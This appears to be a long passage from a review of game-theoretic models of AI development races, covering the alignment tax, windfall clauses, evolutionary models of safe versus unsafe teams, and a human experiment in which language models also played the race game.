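Emery-Xu and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. It implies that teams understand research well enough to know exactly how much they will gain from each safety measure they skip. When luck matters enough, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge even between bitter rivals, so which is safer depends on the form of the contest.

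Armstrong and colleagues' model also lets teams adjust safety by tiny amounts. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states can only race or pause, and two outcomes appear that they say the earlier model lacks. In one, both states would rather pause together than race together, but each fears being the only one to pause. In the other, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. The all-or-nothing choice and the element of luck must be responsible for these outcomes. Roussel and colleagues attribute them partly to letting a catastrophe be worse than losing the race, but that change only rescales enmity.

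### If the loser can also cause a disaster

In the original model, only the winner's safety counts. At full enmity and with public capabilities, the follower takes no precautions, but this adds no risk in the model because the follower never finishes.

If teams run dangerous tests along the way, the follower's recklessness also adds to the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that safety falls by half at full enmity when both teams' safety counts equally and neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. At an enmity of 0.5, by their formula, it falls by only a quarter.

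Under private knowledge and less than full enmity, weak teams become more careful because their safety now matters even if they lose. Moderately strong teams become the most dangerous, and they win more often than weak ones.

### Is safety a penalty at all?

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the model in words, treating safety precautions as a penalty on a team's performance. *Superintelligence 28*, a post from an online reading group on the book, points out that this description is incomplete, because if safety only lowered performance, nobody would invest in it, with or without a race. The formal model avoids this problem because the winner bears the consequences of its own safety choice.

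In the same post, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubts that safety and capability conflict. Customers may reward careful firms, and systems that work closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. The model's tax could then be zero or negative, in which case every team would choose full safety. One participant replied that such cases need no intervention, so it makes sense to study those in which incentives discourage safety. That is fair advice about where to work, but it doesn't answer Brundage's question about how large the tax is. The model can't be used to estimate the tax either, because μ is an input.

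Other readers raised similar points in online discussions of the paper. One said the paper counts what firms gain by skimping on safety but omits the damage that accidents and privacy breaches do to their reputation. Others answered that a ruthless organisation can manage its reputation by hiding the damage, as the Soviet government tried to do after Chernobyl. Concern for reputation would lower the effective tax, but only for precautions that also prevent the smaller failures customers can see.

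A more damaging objection is that each team in the model sets its safety level once and keeps it until the race ends. A real laboratory that came to believe its own work was close to dangerous might become much more careful. Learning about its own capability could then make it safer, contrary to the model's result for private knowledge. The objection applies less to the result about rivals' capabilities.

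Another complaint was that a risk of exactly zero is implausible. The zero comes from the definition of s, since s = 1 means that no disaster can happen. If the best available precautions still leave some danger, then 1/(en) is the threshold at which teams take all of those precautions, and some danger remains. In the model, teams also know exactly how safe they are. One reader thought it more likely that a company would trust a separate safety team with a set of remote kill switches and be wrong about how well they worked.

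In the abstract of the 2016 version, Armstrong and colleagues added the caution that the model's practical lessons depend on its results holding up in more realistic models.

### Sharing the winnings

Safety depends on enmity as well as on the tax, so a policy can make the race safer without lowering the tax. One candidate is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under this clause, firms promise to give a share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a promise to the model.

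Let w be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let d measure how bad a firm considers the donation, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). A safe win is then worth 1 − wd to the winner and 1 − wd − (1 − w)e to a loser. Dividing both by 1 − wd gives the original race with a lower enmity:

e(1 − w)/(1 − wd).

Under public knowledge, the tax and enmity affect risk only through their product, τe, so halving enmity reduces risk as much as halving the tax. Under private knowledge, cutting the tax reduces risk more than cutting enmity, because even friendly teams take risks.

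The example here has two firms, a tax of 0.5, an enmity of 0.5 and a donation enmity d of 0.3. The firms sign before they know their capabilities, which then become public:

| Share pledged | Disaster probability | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 14% | 0.62 |
| All | 0% | 0.70 |

Firms do best by promising to give away the entire prize, because they value the extra safety more than the money. They would accept a full pledge for any d up to 0.42. With five firms, the race is more dangerous and the limit on d rises to 0.67, so firms would sign even if they liked the donation less than a rival's victory. The clause takes effect only if every firm signs, to stop firms from waiting for others to sign.

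Firms can also sign after they learn their capabilities. A leader whose safety would otherwise be 0.4 can reach full safety with a pledge of 68 percent. Signing raises its payoff from 0.40 to 0.80, even though it is already winning.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* also argues that firms that sign early will not want to leave later, which would make their promises credible. But in the example, a full pledge gives the leader 0.7, so a leader whose safety would exceed 0.7 without the clause would rather have no clause. The lead is large enough for this 68 percent of the time with two firms and 38 percent with five. A winner might also be able to break its promise, since the profits that trigger the clause could help it obstruct the courts.

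But the leaders who want to leave are the ones who would have been fairly safe anyway. If every such leader in the two-firm example could cancel the clause before choosing its safety level, the probability of disaster would be about 2 percent, compared with 23 percent if neither firm had signed.

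## The alignment tax defined as lost performance, cost and delay, 2016 to 2022

In the model that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016, the tax is a number without units, 1/μ, which no laboratory could work out from its own accounts or schedule. Over the next six years, AI safety researchers described the same tax in units familiar to developers, such as months, money and test scores. They mostly wanted to know whether careful developers could keep up with careless ones, so their definitions take some work to fit into a race model.

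### Half as long again

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, expressed the alignment tax as a delay. Aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI) means making it pursue the goals its builders intend. He compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power, one that hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25 percent, and one that takes every possible shortcut. He claimed that the careful project will normally take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

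The careful project therefore takes at least three years if the careless one takes two, and at least twelve years if the careless one takes ten. In terms of the speed multiplier v, the careless team works at least 1.5 times as fast in the short project and at least 1.2 times in the long one.

Yudkowsky had no data on AI projects and argued from other kinds of engineering. NASA, for example, has written almost error-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line. He also expected AI projects to be delayed by longer tests, more approvals, extra tools for inspecting the system, and human monitors who can't be hurried. These make some delay very likely, but they don't show that it would be as much as half.

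A project that only just meets the 25 percent condition fails almost three times in four. If success means a system that causes no disaster, the estimate gives the time needed to reach a safety level slightly above 0.25, and a level of 0.9 could take far longer.

### Paying the tax or reducing it

Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano wanted a name for the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is as competent as possible. He described this gap as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

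*Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the LessWrong forum, describes two extremes: no tax, which leaves no reason to deploy an unaligned system, and the maximum tax, at which alignment removes all of a system's performance. For a proportional drag, these extremes are τ = 0 and τ = 1. For an additive drag, the maximum is the team's capability, so it differs from team to team. *The case for a negative alignment tax* suggests, as Brundage did, that τ could also be negative.

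Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. Companies and governments can accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. Or researchers can reduce the tax, by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing ones easier to align.

Both options have a counterpart in Armstrong and colleagues' model. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety s is lead/(τe), so the performance it is willing to give up, τs, is lead/e. τ determines how much safety the leader gets for that lost performance. Lower enmity (e) makes the leader willing to give up more, up to the amount that full safety requires.

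However, Christiano's tax is narrower than the one in race models. The overview slide in his post *AI alignment landscape* (2019) separates alignment from competence, and the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment that the tax applies only to alignment. The safety level s usually covers every way the winner's system could cause a disaster, including mistakes by a system with the right goals. The total sacrifice needed to reach s could therefore be larger than the alignment tax.

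### Why firms might all skip safety

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) includes commercial losses in what companies may give up for safety. Besides spending time and money on testing, a careful firm may lose the advantage of being first. It may also have to limit its product, for example by lowering a self-driving car's top speed, or give up revenue by refusing to build some kinds of facial recognition. The argument holds even if safety work speeds up development a little, as long as the firm could speed it up more by spending the same money elsewhere.

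Askell and colleagues describe a spiral in which each firm cuts safety to keep up with the others. They treat this as a collective action problem because every firm would prefer that all were careful, but each expects to do better by being careless. They think drug companies mostly avoid the problem because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the seller.

A firm's choice depends on its payoffs and on how far it trusts its rival. Suppose the payoffs to one firm are:

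| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Firm is careless | 3 | 1 |

If the firm thinks its rival will be careful with probability z, it expects 4z from being careful and 3z + (1 − z) from being careless. Being careful is better if z is above one half. If a careless firm got 5 instead of 3 against a careful rival, being careful would never be better, although two careful firms would still get 4 each and two careless ones only 1 each.

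Askell and colleagues list five factors that favour cooperation, namely more trust and a helpful change in any of the four payoffs. A lower tax should change two of the payoffs. A careful firm would lose less ground to a careless rival, which raises its payoff above 0, and a careless firm would gain less over a careful rival, which lowers its payoff below 3. Raising the first payoff from 0 to 0.5 alone reduces the trust a firm needs to cooperate from one half to one third.

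The pressure to cut safety depends on how much firms gain by being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that firms arriving later often do better, since they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If that is true of AI, a delay does a firm little harm and the pressure is weak.

### Performance, money and months

*Three Kinds of Competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) divides the competitiveness of a safe design into performance, cost and the date at which it is ready. Which matters most depends on how AI develops. If AI improves explosively after some threshold, a project that takes 100 days longer loses, even if its system would be twice as capable at half the price. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, performance and cost matter most and the date hardly matters.

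Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, independently arrived at a similar division in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) and attached units to it. He defines a performance tax as the performance a system loses compared with an unaligned version of it. Researchers usually measure this loss in points on benchmarks, which are standard tests. When OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT, scores fell on some question-answering and translation tests. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing GPT-3's original training data into the new training.

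Leike prefers to measure how much extra computing power the aligned model needs to get back to the old score, because this translates more directly into money. If the model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40 percent, but the correct figure is 30 percent, since the model would have produced one of the four answers anyway.

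A development tax is the money and effort spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who rate the model's answers. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20 percent of the cost of developing GPT-3. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having one aligned well enough to release. The delay was about nine months for GPT-3. By 2022, OpenAI could align a model in three months because it reused data and code. Leike warned against extrapolating from this improvement, since more capable models will eventually need different techniques.

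| Tax | Unit | Place in a race model |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Benchmark points, or extra computing power per task | Lowers performance directly, as in c − τs or c(1 − τs) |
| Development | Share of money or computing power | Reduces the budget that pays for capability, or the team's payoff |
| Time to deployment | Months | Postpones the finishing date, or lowers development speed |

The performance tax can be positive or negative, depending on the test. InstructGPT lost points on some benchmarks, but the tax was negative for the people who compared its answers with those of the original GPT-3. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), although GPT-3 had 175 billion.

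The tax a developer can bear also varies. Leike thought that even 10 percent might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch. But a tax of 1,000 percent could be acceptable on AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't compete for customers. If their work would otherwise cost 1 percent as much as developing the next model, that tax would raise it to 11 percent.

Christiano suggested to Kokotajlo that performance and cost could usually be measured on one scale, as a percentage of overhead, because developers can trade one for the other. Kokotajlo answered that the exchange rate varies too much. Doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter in a gradual economic contest, but as much as cutting it to 1 percent in a political struggle decided by strategy. A race model with a single τ has to assume one exchange rate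 between performance and cost.

### Fixed and marginal costs

A fixed cost is the same however much safety a team chooses, while a marginal cost grows with the safety level or with capability. Leike's development tax is mostly fixed, because he thought aligning a model ten times larger would have taken a similar effort. If that model also cost ten times as much to develop, the same effort would fall from 5–20 percent of the development cost to 0.5–2 percent. Leike noted that in practice companies spend more on aligning their larger models because more is at stake.

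Jensen and colleagues describe Christiano's tax as a marginal cost, but the gap he defined is the total cost of insisting on alignment, including any fixed part. In their model, the tax does grow with capability, because safety becomes more expensive as performance rises.

The distinction matters because the two kinds of cost affect different decisions. Take two teams at full enmity that know neither team's capability. As derived earlier, each chooses a safety level of 1/(2τ), up to a maximum of 1. Suppose each must also pay a fixed cost F to take part, measured as a share of the prize. With even odds of winning, each team expects s/2 − F:

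| Tax size τ | Fixed cost F | Safety level | Expected payoff per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.05 |

A team incurs F whatever s it chooses, so F doesn't affect how it compares safety levels, but halving τ doubles the safety level.

In the last row, both teams expect a loss. One does better by staying out, which gives it 0 at full enmity. The other then has no rival, so it chooses full safety and earns 0.7. A large enough fixed cost can therefore remove the danger by ending the race. Jensen and colleagues can't get this outcome from their model because its teams can't enter or leave the race, but they suggest adding entry and exit in later work.

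The example assumes that every team in the race suffers the fixed performance loss F. If a team could avoid F by doing no safety work, and still had a fair chance of avoiding disaster, then choosing safety would mean losing F, which could change the team's choice. A fixed loss can also matter if only one team suffers it. When capabilities are public and the leader is below full safety, a loss that halves its lead also halves its safety.

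### Recent figures

The newest measurements of the alignment tax are of lost performance. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, using three sets of examples. Its average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge fell from 57.8 percent to between 18.5 and 40.7 percent. When the model first rewrote the examples in its own words, accuracy fell only to between 42.3 and 48.7 percent. With one set, the model gave safe answers 98.4 percent of the time under both methods, but its accuracy was 21.1 percent with the original examples and 42.3 percent with the rewritten ones. The size of the tax therefore depends heavily on the training method, even at the same measured level of safety.

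*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score doesn't drop. Its method trains on safety and reasoning together and removes from each safety update the part that would make reasoning worse. This effectively eliminated the tax in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The definition leaves out how much better the model would have become if all the training had gone into reasoning, which a developer in a race would also want to know. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that existing studies measure different aspects of the trade-off and give no reason to assume that a loss is unavoidable.

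Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for the development or time-to-deployment taxes of models from 2025 or 2026. The latest are Leike's from 2022, which describe a model now several generations old.

None of these figures can serve directly as τ. The smallest loss Xie and colleagues measured was 9.1 points. Even if full safety required that loss, its effect would depend on the gap between the competitors. If the best and worst teams differ by 20 points, τ is 0.46, and two teams at full enmity that don't know either team's capability choose full safety. If they differ by 5 points, τ is 1.8 and the same teams choose a safety level of 0.27. Similarly, a model that answers 98.4 percent of test requests safely does not have a safety level of 0.984, because s is the probability that the winner's system causes no disaster.

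Money and delay still have to be converted into lost capability, because their effect on a race depends on how much capability the money and time would otherwise have produced. A three-month delay uses up three-quarters of a four-month lead but only an eighth of a two-year lead.

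## All-or-nothing safety and the speed advantage of skipping it, 2019 to 2026

In Han and colleagues' model, teams take either all safety precautions or none, and the main disadvantage of taking them is delay. In the model's main example, unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, which is the smallest speed advantage that Yudkowsky's estimate implies for a short project.

### The rules of the race

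A team must complete W steps of development to finish. A safe team completes one step per round and an unsafe team completes v, so the unsafe team finishes after W/v rounds. The first team to finish wins a prize B, and teams that finish together split it. In each round, the teams also divide a market worth b in proportion to their speeds, and a safe team pays a cost c for its precautions. With probability p (no longer performance), an unsafe team suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned.

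Han and colleagues compare average payoffs per round. With two teams, these are:

| Team | Rival | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | B/(2W) + b/2 − c |
| Safe | Unsafe | b/(v + 1) − c |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − p)[vB/W + vb/(v + 1)] |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − p)[vB/(2W) + b/2] |

The prize terms for unsafe teams contain v because these teams collect the prize after fewer rounds. In the standard example, v = 1.5, W = 100, B = 10,000, b = 4 and c = 1. A team that wins the prize alone at the safe speed then gets 100 per round from it, so the market and the running cost of precautions hardly matter.

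### How behaviour spreads

Han and colleagues don't assume that teams work out their best strategy. They use evolutionary game theory, in which teams copy whoever is doing well. A population of 100 teams races in pairs. From time to time, one team compares its average payoff f₁ with another team's payoff f₂, and copies that team with probability

1 / (1 + exp[β(f₁ − f₂)]).

This is the difference form of the contest again, with β in place of decisiveness. Very rarely, a team also switches strategy at random. The population is therefore almost always entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and it spends more time in the state that a random switch is less likely to overturn. In a large population, the risk-dominant strategy prevails, meaning the one that earns more when half the teams use each.

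The standard example gives these payoffs:

| Disaster risk p | Everyone safe | Everyone unsafe | Safe team in an even mix | Unsafe team in an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 62 | 26 | 92 |
| 60% | 51 | 31 | 26 | 46 |
| 70% | 51 | 23 | 26 | 34 |
| 90% | 51 | 8 | 26 | 11 |

At a risk of 20 percent, unsafe conduct spreads and leaves the teams better off. At 60 percent it still spreads, but it cuts the average payoff from 51 to 31. At 90 percent, safe conduct spreads instead.

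### Two thresholds

The exact boundaries are easy to derive without b and c. In units of B/(2W), two safe teams earn 1 each and two unsafe teams earn v(1 − p) each. If an unsafe team meets a safe one, it earns 2v(1 − p) and the safe team earns nothing. Universal safety is therefore better for the teams when 1 > v(1 − p), or

p > 1 − 1/v.

Safety spreads when a safe team earns more in an even mix, which means 1 + 0 > 2v(1 − p) + v(1 − p), or

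p > 1 − 1/(3v).

At v = 1.5 the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent, as Han and colleagues also find. Putting b and c back moves each threshold by about half a percentage point or less. Han and colleagues call the range between the thresholds the "dilemma zone", where teams would do better if all were safe but drift into being unsafe. They argue that regulating a short race is useful only in this zone. Below 33 percent, in their "innovation zone", regulation would make the teams worse off.

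The 33 percent threshold does not show how much risk a society should accept, because the model counts only the teams' payoffs. A product that harms its users or the public does not lower any payoff in these formulas unless the developer suffers too. The thresholds stay the same when a disaster also hurts the rival, because a safe team that meets an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left for the disaster to destroy.

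The upper threshold also depends on the copying process. If every other team is unsafe, a team that becomes safe on its own always loses the race, so it gains by switching only if the disaster risk is above 99 percent. All teams being unsafe therefore remains a Nash equilibrium at risks far above 78 percent. In the model, the population leaves this equilibrium because random switches and imitation can eventually produce enough safe teams to race one another. A few AI developers in a single race may not have enough chances to switch for this to happen.

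More teams make the dilemma zone larger. For n teams, the upper threshold is

1 − 1/(nHₙv), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n.

At v = 1.5, the upper threshold rises from 78 percent for two teams to 88 percent for three and 94 percent for five, because one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones. The lower threshold doesn't change.

### When skipping safety saves almost no time

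A smaller speed advantage should make safety easier to sustain. In this model it helps surprisingly little:

| Speed of unsafe teams (v) | Safety is better for the teams above | Safety spreads above | Width of the dilemma zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1% | 67% | 66 points |
| 1.1 | 9% | 70% | 61 points |
| 1.5 | 33% | 78% | 44 points |
| 2 | 50% | 83% | 33 points |
| 5 | 80% | 93% | 13 points |

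Cutting the speed advantage from 50 percent to 1 percent lowers the upper threshold, the risk above which safety spreads, by only 11 percentage points. It also nearly removes the benefit of being unsafe together, so the dilemma zone grows. At v = 1, a safe team and an unsafe team would tie, and safety would spread at any positive risk. The upper threshold therefore jumps from 0 to 67 percent as soon as unsafe teams are even slightly faster. The subtractive model of Armstrong and colleagues has no such jump.

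The jump occurs because any speed advantage wins the whole prize. At v = 1.01, an unsafe team finishes 100 steps about one round before a safe team, and nothing else in the model can affect the result. Real projects have failed experiments, lucky discoveries and staff departures, which could easily outweigh a 1 percent difference in speed.

Loury's memoryless race replaces the fixed number of steps with arrival rates, so an unsafe team with v = 1.01 beats a safe one only 50.2 percent of the time. A faster rival lowers a team's chance of winning but shortens the race by the same proportion, so each team's payoff per round is the same against any rival. The unsafe team's payoff per round is v(1 − p) times the safe team's. Both thresholds therefore become 1 − 1/v, and the dilemma zone disappears.

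That complete disappearance relies on counting payoffs per round, which makes sense if the loser can go straight into another race of equal value. For a race that happens only once, it is more natural to count the prize itself. Two safe teams then do better than two unsafe ones at any positive risk, since finishing early has no value in itself. The risk at which safety spreads depends on how much luck there is:

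| Speed of unsafe teams (v) | The faster team always wins | Memoryless race |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 67% | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 18% |

Under either way of counting, the dilemma at small speed advantages comes from the assumption that the faster team always wins. AI development probably lies between the two extremes, because developers build on past work but can't predict their finishing dates to within a percent, so the wide dilemma zone at v = 1.5 is more believable than the one at v = 1.01.

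### Catching unsafe teams and slowing them down

Han and colleagues also assume that in each round outsiders may discover a team ignoring precautions, in which case the team earns nothing from the market that round. This makes no difference to a short race, because the team loses an income of about 2 but keeps its chance at a prize worth 150 per round. Even exclusion from the market for many rounds does not change the thresholds.

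The penalty is the weak part of this scheme. If teams caught being unsafe forfeited the prize instead, safety would spread at v = 1.5 and a disaster risk of 60 percent as long as regulators caught at least 45 percent of unsafe teams. *Both eyes open* (2023) examines how governments could get such detection by paying private regulators to oversee AI companies. It finds that governments should pay the regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour. Paying only for each catch destabilises the market for regulators, perhaps because a regulator that deterred everyone would earn nothing.

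Another approach is to remove the speed advantage. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), safe teams can slow down unsafe rivals, for example by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to collaborate, but doing so slows the safe teams too. If a safe team gives up 0.3 steps per round to take 1 step per round from an unsafe rival, the safe team's speed falls to 0.7 and the rival's to 0.5. The safe team now wins, though it needs about 142 rounds instead of 100.

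Punishment can work even when it greatly slows the punisher. If both sides lose so much speed that neither can finish, the unsafe team no longer gains anything by meeting a safe one, and punishers prevail over unsafe teams throughout the dilemma zone. Punishment that slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little suppresses unsafe conduct even when risk is low and teams would be better off acting unsafely. Rewarding safe rivals avoids this problem, but teams that accept rewards without giving any always do better than the givers, so givers stay rare.

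To avoid punishing teams in low-risk races, a regulator would need to know the risk in advance. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way around this. Before racing, two teams can agree to be safe, and only a team that breaks the agreement faces punishment. If a team openly refuses, its rival is free to race unsafely too. At low risk, most teams refuse and race unsafely. At intermediate risk, teams that commit and punish cheats come to dominate, because a team that refuses no longer gets a slower rival. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some teams make the agreement and then break it.

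These results show that changing a team's speed helps, but the changes involved are large. Taking 1 step per round from a team with a speed of 1.5 slows it by two-thirds. A rival laboratory probably could not do that by complaining to the press or withholding cooperation, though a government might be able to.

### Copying the rival's last move

Han and colleagues add a strategy that is safe in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move, which can sustain cooperation in many repeated games. In a short race, adding it leaves both thresholds unchanged. At v = 1.5, an unsafe rival is half a step ahead after one round, and a team that then matches its speed stays half a step behind until the rival wins.

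Conditional strategies matter more in very long races, where the prize is so distant that teams' payoffs depend mostly on the market income from each round. With b = 4, c = 1 and no detection, Han and colleagues' formulas imply that conditional safety spreads against unsafe conduct when the risk exceeds 25 percent, but that teams are better off all being safe only when it exceeds 50 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in some long races.

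But this part of the result depends on a questionable entry in their payoff table. A conditional team that meets an unsafe one is unsafe in every round after the first, yet its entry includes no risk of disaster. If it ran the same risk as its rival, conditional safety would spread only when the disaster risk is above 50 percent, which is also when it is better for everyone. Strict monitoring can still produce excessive caution. If outsiders detect unsafe conduct in half of all rounds, unconditional safety spreads at any disaster risk, even though the teams would do better without it when that risk is below 33 percent.

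### Teams with many rivals and teams with few

In the models so far, any team could meet any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, place up to about a thousand teams on networks, where each team races against and copies only its neighbours. On a square grid, where every team has four neighbours, the results hardly change. On scale-free networks, where most teams have few links and a few hubs have very many, unsafe conduct becomes much rarer in the dilemma zone.

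A likely reason is that a hub's neighbours imitate it. In the standard example with a 60 percent risk, an unsafe hub earns 61 from each safe neighbour, but only 31 once that neighbour has copied it. A safe hub earns 51 from each neighbour that copies it. Safe hubs therefore end up with higher payoffs and are imitated more widely.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some teams permanently safe, starting with the most connected. In short races with a 50 percent risk, converting the most connected teams greatly reduced unsafe conduct among the others. With a 10 percent risk, where teams do better by skipping safety, the effect on other teams was smaller. In long races, converting only the most connected team, 0.1 percent of the population, usually made every team safe, whether or not that was better for the teams.

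The benefit of hubs vanishes when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each team's earnings by its number of rivals. The benefit therefore depends on the assumption that a hub can win a separate prize in each of its many races. That assumption could describe companies that sell AI products in dozens of markets, but it fits poorly with a few developers all racing each other for one decisive lead.

### The race played by people

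Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this game online for money. They recruited 471 participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

Each participant played one race against one other person. In every round, both chose between a safe move, which advanced them by 1 step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them by 1.5. The earnings per round follow from the original model with v = 1.5, b = 4 and c = 1:

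| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared them. The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the winner's share of unsafe moves, so with a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had been unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent risk.

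The maximum risk, p, was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that two players who are always safe expect 59 units each, and two who are always unsafe expect 68(1 − p), so safety is better for the pair when p is above 13 percent. From their payoffs, always being safe is risk-dominant over always being unsafe when p is above 66 percent. These thresholds differ from those of the original model because nobody can finish early. The 10 percent group is below both thresholds, the 60 percent group is between them, and the 90 percent group is above both.

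They also built an evolutionary model with two conditional strategies, both of which copy the rival after the first round. One starts safe and the other starts unsafe. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, report its predictions when teams copy success reliably, and these differ sharply from what people did:

| Maximum setback risk | Participants | Unsafe moves, from round 2 | Prediction |
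|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 99% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 2% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would behave more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. The 10 percent group, which they added later, had a rate of unsafe moves about eight percentage points higher, a difference that was barely statistically significant. People's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, didn't predict their behaviour.

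The model comes closer to the data if copying is nearly random, but a model with that much noise predicts a middling rate of unsafe moves under almost any rules. The mismatch doesn't refute the thresholds, because they describe behavior after many rounds of imitation and these participants played only once. But it suggests that people new to such a race won't change sharply from unsafe to safe play at a critical risk level.

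### The rival's last move and falling behind

Since the registered predictions had failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just been unsafe, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. Players who made an unsafe choice in the first round also made more unsafe choices later, though this link was weaker.

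Some of the association with the rival's move may reflect differences between pairs. In a second analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han let each pair have its own general level of unsafe play. When the player had made a safe move, the association with the rival's move then fell by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance. They warn against reading these associations as causal, since each move depends on everything before it.

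The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, falling behind, is weaker still. Its size and direction depend on what both players did in the previous round. The fullest version of the main analysis implies these changes in the odds of an unsafe choice for a player who is one step further behind:

| Moves in the previous round | Odds of an unsafe choice |
|---|---|
| Both safe | 34% higher |
| Only the rival unsafe | 8% higher |
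| Only the player unsafe | 16% lower |
| Both unsafe | 19% lower |

Only the first effect has its own reported significance test, and it is barely significant (p = 0.048). Players who were behind seem to have become slightly safer after their own unsafe moves. The experiment is better evidence that people respond recklessly to others' recklessness than that trailing makes them reckless.

### What a laboratory race can show

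Han and colleagues' original model assumed that a team was always safe, never safe, or conditionally safe after a safe start, but the game allows other strategies. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that a player who makes one unsafe move and then copies the rival beats an always-safe player by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that move carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback. Always being safe is therefore not an equilibrium in any of the three groups. This casts doubt on the original model's compliance zone above 78 percent, because safety prevails there only if a team can't choose to be unsafe just once.

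The rules of the game can also make coming second better than tying. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who are always unsafe tie and expect about 7 units each. If one of them makes a safe first move and then copies its rival, it finishes half a step behind, faces no setback and expects about 17 units. In a real race where a disaster would harm both players, losing would not protect a player in this way.

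Because every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show whether competition itself makes people act less safely. Testing that would require a group that played alone, or one with a smaller prize for winning. Hill and Stein's survey experiment is better evidence on that point. An experiment with a £2 prize also can't show how a company's board would treat a risk to the whole company, or how large v and p are in AI development.

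Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game and compared seven of them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe moves 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54 percent, but it played differently. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did, while the model's choices followed no single strong pattern.

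A language model may also play the game without following it. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the race's state only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17 percent. The human participants had to pass a comprehension test before playing, so their choices are easier to interpret as responses to the race.

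## When cheaper safety leads racers to take more risk, 2021 to 2022

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, halving everyone's tax can double the level of safety, and no team goes faster as a result. By contrast, some drivers respond to safer cars by driving faster, which cancels part or all of the safety gain. Economists call this risk compensation. Robert Trager and colleagues built two race models in which AI developers also respond to cheaper safety by taking more risk. The bibliography of Jensen and colleagues dates the models' first working papers to 2021.

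### Waiting, caution and full deployment

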